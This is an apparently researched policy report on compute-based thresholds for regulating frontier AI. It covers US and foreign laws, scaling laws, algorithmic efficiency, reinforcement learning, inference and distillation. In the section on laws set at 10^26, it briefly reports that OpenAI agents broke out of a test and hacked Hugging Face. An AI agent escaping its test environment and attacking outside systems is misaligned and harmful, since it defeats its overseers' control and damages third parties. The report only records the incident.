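Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so the definition of "advanced" matters far more than it does in a disclosure law. Schiff's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes its subject as "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". Neither that phrase nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues gives a number of operations. Developers would have a strong reason to stay just below the threshold, because they could release a model at once while a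 competitor just above it waited for a licence.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would cover "frontier models", again without a numerical threshold (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Most of this would start only after 18 months.

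The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to developing them. Compute is one of the main inputs, so CAISI could presumably require a company to cap the compute it uses. All the thresholds described above let a developer use as much compute as it likes if it accepts the duties.

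### Restrictions without a threshold

While Congress debated definitions, the Trump administration restricted particular models without using a published definition. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, whose title the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) gives as "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The order set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, with government access up to 30 days before release, and stated that it was not intended to create a licensing requirement.

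On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

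That description seems fair, because a review is hardly voluntary if a developer knows the government can force its product off the market. The administration has also kept adding requirements. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

Officials who act case by case, rather than by a compute threshold, can consider what a model does in tests. They can act against a dangerous model however little compute it took and leave a large but harmless one alone. But a developer can't know in advance what will lead to a restriction, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat competing companies alike. A company that depends on the government's goodwill for its next release may also be reluctant to challenge a decision in court.

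The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have dealt with much of this. It made its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have had to give written reasons and prove the case at a hearing, and the developer could then have gone to court. The power would have covered only models above the 10^26 threshold, and its use would have depended on evidence about the particular model. That is a sensible approach, though the Secretary would have had no power under the bill over a dangerous model trained with less compute.

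### The thresholds compared

| Law or proposal | Threshold (operations) | What else must be true | Effect of crossing it | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for mainly biological data | Nothing | Report on training, security and tests | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Safeguards and audits; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Vetoed September 2024 |
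| US AI diffusion rule | 10^26 | Closed weights | Licence to export the weights, with exemptions for allies | Abandoned May 2025 |
| US Treasury investment rule | 10^23 to notify; 10^25 to prohibit (10^24 for mainly biological data) | Certain deals with Chinese AI companies | Investor notifies the Treasury or stays out | In force since January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23, indicative | Can generate text, speech, images or video | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
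| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25, rebuttable | General-purpose model | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | General-purpose model; revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Transparency and incident reports; safety framework for large developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for large developers | Safety duties; incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect January 2027 |
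| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 | Most advanced techniques and serious, widespread risk | Risk management and reports to the ministry | In force since January 2026; fines delayed |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | 10^26 | Revenue and spending tests for the heavier duties | Reports, then audits, then independent verification | Since revised; not law |
| MONITOR Act | None in the announcement | Advanced model | Approval before release | Introduced 3 December; not law |
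| SAFE AI Act | None in the announcement | Frontier model | Federal tests and safety standards | Discussion draft |

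## How well does training compute predict capability and risk?

Compute thresholds rest on the assumptions that models trained with more compute are more capable, and that more capable models are more dangerous. The first assumption holds well when one model took a hundred times as much compute as another, but only loosely for models near the same threshold. The second is much weaker, because harm also depends on who can use a model, what they use it for and how well other people are protected.

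### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best measure available for picking out models that deserve a closer look. They call its correlation with capability its most important feature and perhaps its most disputed. A developer can estimate compute before training, when there is no model to test. Counting operations takes little work, and the count doesn't go out of date as a test does once every model gets full marks.

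A compute threshold is also hard to game. A developer that uses less compute to stay below it will get a weaker model, unless its methods improve. If the law used a test score instead, the developer might lower the score without making the model much less capable. Cloud companies can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. Because compute costs money, a high threshold spares small companies and university laboratories.

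Some of these advantages have shrunk since 2024. Counting compute is harder now that developers do so much work on models after the main training run, and falling prices let smaller companies cross a fixed threshold. But regulators still have no other measure they can use so early.

Heim and Koessler argue that crossing a compute threshold should lead to notification, tests and a risk assessment, and that the results, rather than compute alone, should decide which safeguards the model needs. They would allow some precautions from the start, such as strong security, if the developer can drop them once tests show they are unnecessary. In general, they think cruder metrics should trigger duties that are cheaper and easier to reverse. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before starting a full ecological assessment.

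The researcher Sara Hooker doubts that fixed thresholds will work, and calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of thresholds, since a crude filter can be useful if better tests follow it. They are right in principle, but a filter that is too crude will select the wrong models for testing.

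### Scaling laws

The idea that more compute makes better models comes largely from scaling laws, which researchers found by training many models of different sizes and comparing their error, or "loss". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is high if it gave a low probability to the token that came next.

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind published a widely used formula for the loss, L:

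L = E + A / P^α + B / D^β

P and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the error that remains however large the model and its data become, partly because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the developer adds data. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from experiments.

A bigger model and more training data both take more compute, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between them, and a bad choice wastes compute. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Its successor, Chinchilla, had a quarter of the parameters but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it did better on most tests with only slightly more compute.

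If a developer balances model size and training data well, the avoidable part of the loss falls steadily as compute rises, but each improvement takes far more compute than the last. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, estimate that halving it requires roughly 90 times the compute. At that rate, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the avoidable loss.

However, loss only measures how well a model predicts text, and people care about what it can do. Fogelson and colleagues use a simple model of how the two are related. If a correct answer needs T tokens in a row to be right, the chance of getting it is about e^(−loss × T), counting only the avoidable loss. For an answer of 100 tokens, this gives:

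| Avoidable loss per token | Compute, relative to the first row | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 1 | 0.03% |
| 0.04 | 90 | 2% |
| 0.02 | 8,100 | 14% |
| 0.01 | 729,000 | 37% |

The loss halves in every row, but someone testing the first model would conclude that it can't do the task at all. An ability can therefore seem to appear suddenly even though the loss has fallen smoothly. The calculation is idealised because it treats each token as independent and allows no recovery from a mistake. Real tasks are less regular, and Heim and Koessler note that performance on some of them fell as models got larger, then in some cases rose again with even larger models.

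### How closely compute tracks measured capability

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. Its method estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the scores. Epoch AI uses this method for its Capabilities Index, on which GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150.

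Capability rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute added a similar number of points. The researchers didn't use compute to calculate the scores, so the scoring method did not create this relationship. In three generations of Meta's Llama models, a tenfold increase added about 7 to 11 points on Epoch AI's scale. The range is wide, and each generation included only four models.

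*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers a larger sample of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It compares training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. Ten times the compute typically raised a score of 50% to about 69%.

Compute accounted for only 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, or 45% among 122 models from major developers. In the full sample, compute, release period and developer together accounted for 53%, and differences between individual models accounted for the rest. Even after allowing for developer and release period, a model at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

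Mertens and colleagues also attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. This share is higher than the 32% because it comes from breaking down the scores of two models, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best at the start and end of the period. Their compute differed by a factor of nearly 5,000, far more than their efficiency did. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outsider's estimate.

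A legal threshold has to separate models that are much closer together in compute. If the efficiency differences follow a bell curve and one company releases two models at about the same time, the model with 100 times the compute would score higher about 99% of the time. That falls to about 87% with ten times the compute and about 70% with three times. Compute is therefore a good way to identify a group of very advanced models, but a poor reason to treat a model just above 10^25 operations very differently from one just below.

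Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) consider training compute the best proxy available before a model's release, but warn that it doesn't reliably predict performance on individual tasks. Their study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, recommends using thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

Other test results support this warning. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that above 10^24 operations, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. Scores on a set of hard mathematics problems rose by about 17 points, but with much more scatter. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on the same kind of mathematics problems, the efficiency gap grew from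 41 times to 186 times. This variation between tests is a serious weakness for regulation, because governments worry more about particular abilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to make a pathogen, than about average scores.

Simple comparisons of compute and capability can also overstate compute's effect. Epoch AI points out that capability is strongly correlated with release date as well as compute. Newer models tend to be larger and to use better methods, so a chart of compute against test scores mixes the two effects. Mertens and colleagues allow for this by comparing models released in the same period.

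Most of this evidence is about older kinds of model. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no data on the compute used for that reasoning. Denain had no compute estimates for many of the top models. Erben and colleagues say the link between pre-training compute and capability has already weakened as developers rely more on other methods. Today's leading developers publish too little for outsiders to measure how much it has weakened.

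### From capability to harm

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. A capability threshold is based on what the model can do, such as give instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. A risk threshold sets a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, for example by capping how much a model may raise the chance that terrorists acquire such a weapon.

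Other industries use risk thresholds directly. Under American aviation guidance, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can estimate AI risks with similar confidence, so Koessler and colleagues recommend using compute to choose which models to examine, capability to decide when a model needs more safeguards, and risk estimates to help set the capability limits.

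Two models with the same training compute and the same abilities can pose very different risks. Suppose 1,000 people want to use a model for online fraud. One company runs its model on its own servers and blocks 95% of them, so 50 get help. Another company publishes the weights of an equally capable model, and the fraudsters remove its safeguards with a little fine-tuning, so all 1,000 get help. This invented example shows how access and safeguards could make a twentyfold difference to risk at the same level of compute. Security also matters because a thief who copies the first company's weights can remove the safeguards too.

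Restricting access may only delay the spread of AI capabilities. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

A model's risk also depends on how people use it. A bad film recommendation does little damage, but a wrong answer could kill a patient if a hospital relies on the same model to decide whom to treat first. More capable models usually make fewer mistakes, but people trust them with more important work. Heim and Koessler say there is no data to show which effect is larger.

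The relationship between capability and harm also varies by danger. Fogelson and colleagues point out that some harms depend mainly on whether a model passes a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Once a model can do that, further improvement may add little danger, and cheaper models will eventually reach the same level. Other harms depend on how many targets an attacker can reach, or on whether the attacker's model is better than the defender's. The largest models are likely to remain the main concern for these harms. But defenders can use them too, so a new ability may become less dangerous as people repair the weaknesses it exposes.

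Some serious harms have little to do with advanced abilities. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) covers large-scale discrimination and misinformation, which can build up as many organisations use fairly ordinary systems. Heim and Koessler say that rules about how people use AI should deal with problems such as discrimination, and that most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute.

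Usage statistics would probably help regulators assess risk better than training compute does, but they are hard to collect and exist only after a model's release. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes this trade-off, noting that regulators can measure training compute reliably, though it may be a poor proxy for risk.

### Specialised biology models

A model that predicts the shapes of proteins might help an expert design a toxin, even though it can't write an essay or a computer program. Heim and Koessler distinguish narrow biological tools, such as AlphaFold 2, from language models trained on large amounts of biological sequence data, such as ESM3. They cite an estimate that the narrow tools generally need about one-hundredth as much compute as general-purpose models.

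Executive Order 14110 accounted for this by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for biology models. By July 2024, outside researchers had estimated that one biology model exceeded it, while no developer had officially reported a model above the general threshold. California's frontier law has no biological threshold and applies only to general-purpose models, so it would not cover a specialised biology model, however much compute was used to train it.

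Lowering the threshold may not solve the problem. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in biology, because data quality matters much more for narrow biological tools and researchers know little about how these tools improve with scale. Even some university laboratories can afford to cross a threshold as low as 10^23. Regulators couldn't reliably identify these models by a general capability score either. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low on its index despite being very capable in their own field.

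### Models on the wrong side of the line

A threshold produces a false positive when it catches a model that doesn't need the extra oversight, and a false negative when it misses one that does. The table below tests the European threshold of 10^25 operations on four models, assuming that regulators want to examine every model with an index score of at least 135. The scores, with uncertainty ranges in brackets, come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

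| Model | Training compute | Capability score | Above 10^25? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | About 4 × 10^27 (outside estimate) | 137 (131–139) | Yes | Correctly caught |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 128 (115–131) | Yes | False positive |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 4 × 10^24 | 139 (135–141) | No | False negative |
| Llama 2 70B | About 8 × 10^23 | 114 (96–117) | No | Correctly left out |

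The figure for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, is based on the published size of its base model, the amount of data used to train that model, and Erben and colleagues' statement that about 20% of R1's compute was used for later training.

No compute threshold could classify all four models correctly, because DeepSeek-R1 scores higher than Llama 3.1 405B with about a ninth of the compute. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26, because the current one catches older models that probably don't pose systemic risks. That would remove the false positive among these four but still miss DeepSeek-R1. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would catch DeepSeek-R1 but also weaker models such as Llama 3.1 70B, which scores 125.

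A score of 135 measures only capability. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1, whereas OpenAI kept GPT-4.5 on its own servers. A regulator concerned about misuse might therefore worry more about DeepSeek-R1, even if the two were equally capable.

Very low compute thresholds would catch many harmless systems. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compares the compute needed for several kinds of large-scale attack with the compute that businesses and universities use for ordinary work, such as transcribing customer calls, filtering spam and predicting protein structures. It finds that limits low enough to block the attacks would significantly disrupt this work.

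False positives do less harm under a reporting rule than under a licensing rule, where each one could delay a useful product by months. False negatives need a different remedy, such as the European Commission's power to designate models below the threshold. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes a sensible way to combine compute with other evidence. Every high-compute model would receive a minimum level of scrutiny, and a model that tests show to be dangerous would never be exempt because it used little compute.

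## Why can a model below the threshold be as capable as one above it?

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In his X post, quoted in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), he wrote that these include "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same claim that day in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and added that many of the models used "considerably less".

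In early 2025, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its best model, was not a 10^26-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note that the programmer Simon Willison reposted. At the price Clark estimated in 2024, $30 million would buy about 3 × 10^25 operations.

McCandlish didn't name the models, give a total for any of them or explain how Anthropic counts. According to backslashN, a follow-up post clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after the main training run. It is unclear whether the figure also includes generating training data, or training a larger model that was then used to train a smaller one.

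"Most" also allows for exceptions among the biggest models. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs in the same thread, thinks several versions of Claude Opus fell below 10^26, while Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 went above it. He had previously guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 series, so that guess was probably at least three times too high.

### What this means for laws set at 10^26

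California, New York and South Korea all set their threshold at 10^26 operations, so many of this year's Claude models fall outside their definitions. Anthropic probably still has to publish a safety framework in California, because its largest models seem to exceed the threshold. But the state requires a transparency report only for a new frontier model, so the company could release a very capable model at 8 × 10^25 without one. A developer whose best model was that size would have no duties under California's Act.

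Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors.

McCandlish also said that reliance on 10^26 had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. In July OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. California said the hack fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. But compute may not be the whole explanation, because under the Act, loss of control over a model is reportable only if someone dies or is injured. Lowering the compute threshold wouldn't change that. A state report in November recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, according to Governor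 of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Those standards could cover developers below the compute threshold.

backslashN calls the disclosure "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. At the rate Meta got from its processors, about 11,000 H100s could perform 3 × 10^25 operations in three months. A site that size might draw 10 to 15 megawatts, and outsiders already have trouble finding sites below 100 megawatts. Nesov replies that the effect on such agreements depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need.

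### Better training methods

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from each operation. It improves when researchers find a better model design, choose better training data or set up the training run more sensibly. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay quoted by Willison, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a constant flow of such improvements, large and small. He guessed in January 2025 that together they cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about four each year.

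*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a scaling law to older and newer models to separate the effect of better methods from that of greater size. It found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a nearly threefold reduction each year.

If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 after about 2.1 years (log 10 divided by log 3), and 10^24 after 4.2. The answer depends heavily on the rate:

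| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | Slow end of the 2024 range | 3.9 years |
| 3 times | Close to the central estimate | 2.1 years |
| 4 times | Amodei's guess | 1.7 years |
| 5.3 times | Fast end of the 2024 range | 1.4 years |

Estimates based on test scores instead of loss are higher still, sometimes well above tenfold a year. They probably overstate the gains from better methods alone, because newer models have often had reasoning training and their training data may have included similar questions.

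Researchers disagree about where the gains come from. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023. They tested important innovations one at a time on small models and added published estimates for others, but could explain less than a hundredfold. They concluded that most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with scale. If they are right, new methods help a company training a small model much less than the averages suggest, and help a company training a huge one more.

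That study and the 2024 one both cover only the period up to early 2023. In a later forum exchange, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, one of the researchers pointed out that both leave out reinforcement learning and several newer techniques. Estimates of how much overall progress comes from algorithms also differ. Mertens and colleagues attributed most progress to compute, while the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of it to algorithms.

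Progress may have sped up this year. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed dataset from its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This doesn't show how much of the change came from better methods rather than bigger training runs. Capability measures haven't sped up as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the loss curve is partly an artefact of measurement.

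Nesov guesses that methods new in 2026 improve a model about as much as tripling its training compute. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, as he supposes, a developer using those methods could now match it with about 10^26. The compute needed for that capability would have fallen within a year from well above the American thresholds to roughly their level.

### Reinforcement learning

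Pretraining loss measures a model before reinforcement learning begins, so two models with the same loss started that stage about equally good. Kaplan used this to compare several models on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures for OpenAI's:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
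| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

Three Claude Sonnet models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) show the same pattern, with nearly identical losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. At the 7 to 11 points that each tenfold increase in compute added in Meta's Llama models, OpenAI would have needed at least a hundred times as much pretraining compute to get the same gain, if Anthropic's scale is comparable to Epoch AI's. (Some of the gain comes from o3 reasoning at length before it answers, which also uses compute after training.)

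In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the same data as showing that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work after pretraining. GPT-5.2's pretraining was barely better than that of GPT-4, a model almost three years older. Epoch AI finds that the best capability score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

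Reinforcement learning counts towards the legal totals, but developers initially used so little compute on it that they could scale it up and gain a lot of capability without crossing a threshold. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 1% as many for reinforcement learning. Ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total only from 9.1 × 10^25 to 9.9 × 10^25, which is still below a threshold of 10^26.

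Reinforcement learning can't keep growing for long without adding substantially to total training compute. Once it takes as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Heim and Koessler put all training after pretraining at about 1% in 2024, and Erben and colleagues give a figure of about 20% for DeepSeek-R1. According to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a 2025 forum post, reinforcement learning had almost caught up with pretraining for xAI's Grok 4 and possibly for GPT-5. The post suggests the resulting jump in capability may be a one-time gain, worth less than a year of ordinary progress.

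Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI's pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3, so reinforcement learning explains the period up to late 2025 better than it explains this year.

### More computing after training

A developer or customer can also get better answers from a finished model by using more compute for each answer. The model can work through a problem at greater length, or it can answer many times and a program can pick the best or most common answer.

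In January 2025, DeepSeek measured the effect of having R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model, answer each question repeatedly. Reinforcement learning had raised the model's score on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, from 15.6% to 71%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each question raised the score to 86.7% without further training.

Longer reasoning helps too. In the same month, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues reported in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* that a 32-billion-parameter model's AIME score rose from 50% to 57% when they kept it reasoning after it would normally have stopped.

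This extra work does not add to a model's training compute, and it is tiny by comparison. A model that uses 50 billion parameters for each token needs about 10^15 operations to write a 10,000-token answer. Writing 64 such answers takes 6.4 × 10^16 operations, less than a hundred-millionth of the European threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the American and European thresholds do not account for inference. Its hypothetical example is a capability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers once, but 10^24 if the model can sample repeatedly and reason for longer.

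That hundredfold saving applies only to some tasks. Voting works in mathematics because correct answers match each other, and computer code is fairly easy to test. Picking the best of 64 business plans is much harder, and more sampling doesn't help if the model never produces a good answer. Extra compute also brings diminishing returns. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI, and using 172 times as much compute raised its score only to 87.5%.

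The cost of extra inference also recurs with every question, whereas training improves every later answer. Extra inference is therefore more useful to someone with a few valuable problems, such as an intelligence agency looking for flaws in one piece of software, than to a fraudster sending a million messages. But it is quickly getting cheaper. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

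### Distillation and reuse

DeepSeek distilled R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series by fine-tuning that model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The model then scored 72.6% on the AIME math exam. When DeepSeek instead trained a model of the same size with large-scale reinforcement learning, that model scored only 47%.

Training the original Qwen model took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations by the design formula. Fine-tuning would have added less than 0.1% to that, even at 10,000 tokens per example. The smaller model's total excludes the roughly 4 × 10^24 operations used to train R1. Including them would have roughly doubled the total but left it below 10^25. If the teacher had taken 3 × 10^26 operations to train, including them would have put the student far above every threshold now in force.

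The European rule that leaves out the teacher's training makes some sense. If the teacher's full total were added to every student's, a tiny model that summarises emails could count as a frontier model. But a student may gain very little of its teacher's ability or most of it, and a count of operations doesn't show how much.

The same thing can happen inside one company. Nesov suspects that Anthropic made Opus 4.8 partly by distilling the larger Mythos 5. If so, and if Anthropic counts compute by the European method, its total for Opus could be below 10^26 even though the model depended on a training run that exceeded that figure.

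The European one-third rule for modified models also leaves out compute inherited from the original model, and the totals exclude the experiments that taught researchers how to train efficiently. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, AI companies use most of their compute for experiments. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations may therefore result from a research programme that used many times more, and a rival without that programme would struggle to reproduce the model.

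Developers could also deliberately arrange their training to stay under a threshold.

### Hooker's critique and the reply

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, doubted fixed thresholds largely because developers can get more from the same training compute. *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, which she published in July 2024, lists better data, fine-tuning, distillation and computation at inference as ways to do this.

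One of Hooker's examples was that Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a model with 22 times as many parameters. But Meta trained Llama 3 8B on far more text, so by the design formula Falcon took only about five times as much compute. This makes the example weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it looks, though a fivefold gap is still large for models released less than a year apart.

Events since the paper have supported Hooker's main point. Reasoning models arrived two months after it, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes faster progress on three of the four measures it examined to them. Two years after Hooker's paper, a leading developer says that frontier models fall below 10^26. But Hooker's argument does not show that compute has stopped mattering. McCandlish himself calls it an important foundation of AI research, and nobody has matched the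 best models on a university's budget.

The usual reply is that better methods help everyone, including the companies with the most compute. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown make this argument in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). If methods become three times as efficient, a developer with 10^25 operations can do what used to take 3 × 10^25, and one with 10^27 can do what would have taken 3 × 10^27. The second developer still has a hundred times as much compute and will probably be the first to discover new capabilities, including dangerous ones. Epoch AI adds that companies short of compute have a strong reason to innovate, but those with plenty can test more ideas and check whether they work at scale.

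This is a good reason to watch the largest runs most closely. It gives less support to a fixed threshold such as 10^26, because the largest runs can reach a capability first even when several of the best models are below the threshold. The head start may also be short. The best downloadable models lag by four months on average, far less than the two years it would take for the compute needed to match a capability to fall tenfold, at a rate of threefold a year.

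The reply also assumes that competitors soon share the same methods, which is not always true. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024 and GPT-4.5 two months later. GPT-4.5 came from one of the largest training runs of its time and had clearly better pretraining, yet it scored 137 to o1's 142.5. Even within one company, o1's new method mattered more for a while than a larger training run.

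## Which developers does a fixed threshold catch as computing gets cheaper?

At the prices estimated earlier, a developer can now reach 10^25 operations for $8 million to $32 million. Cheaper chips and bigger budgets push more developers over a fixed threshold, although better methods also let capable models stay below it. Whether small companies then fall under rules written for large ones depends mostly on the law's other criteria. The European Union's 10^25 threshold applies regardless of company size, but Anthropic's proposal for the United States combines the same threshold with a test of company size.

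Epoch AI estimates that AI chips deliver about 30% more computing per dollar each year. That would cut the cost of 10^25 operations to between $2 million and $9 million by 2031, though shortages can interrupt the trend. The number of models above the threshold has grown faster than prices have fallen, mainly because companies have bought far more chips.

### Who has crossed 10^25 and 10^26

Epoch AI has published a list of 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train. The newest date from mid-2025, so today's total must be higher. Twelve developers made them:

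| Developer | Models above 10^25 | Estimated to exceed 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | 8 | None |
| Google (US) | 6 | None |
| Anthropic (US) | 5 | Claude Opus 4 |
| xAI (US) | 2 | Grok-3 |
| Meta (US) | 2 | None |
| Inflection (US) | 2 | None |
| Mistral (France) | 2 | None |
| Zhipu (China) | 2 | None |
| Nvidia (US), ByteDance (China), Huawei (China), Aramco (Saudi Arabia) | 1 each | None |

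Three companies made 19 of the 33, so the number of models can grow quickly without many new developers joining the list.

Many of the estimates are weak. Epoch AI gives no compute figure for eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and lists them because of their quality and their developers' hardware. It inferred the compute of others from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tried it on models whose compute it knew. Another 22 models might belong on the list.

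Outside estimates of the computing used to train GPT-4.5 differ widely. The list gives a figure of 6.4 × 10^25 operations, about a sixtieth of the estimate that Mertens and colleagues used. The lower figure is below the American thresholds, and the higher one is forty times their level.

The number of models above 10^26 is even less certain. The figure for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, is speculative, and Epoch AI thought the true value could be as low as 5 × 10^25. Grok-3, released in February 2025, is the only model on the list that fairly clearly exceeded 10^26.

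### A forecast for 2028

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would cross each threshold. They first estimated how much compute the world would have for AI and how much would go to training. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

As a simplified example, suppose developers have 2 × 10^27 operations for training in a year, and the past pattern implies that a tenth of them go to models that use about 2 × 10^25 each. That tenth is 2 × 10^26 operations, enough for ten such models.

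The forecast gives these ranges, each with a 90% chance of containing the true number:

| Threshold | Models by end of 2026 | Models by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 51–119 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 | 12–38 | 45–148 |

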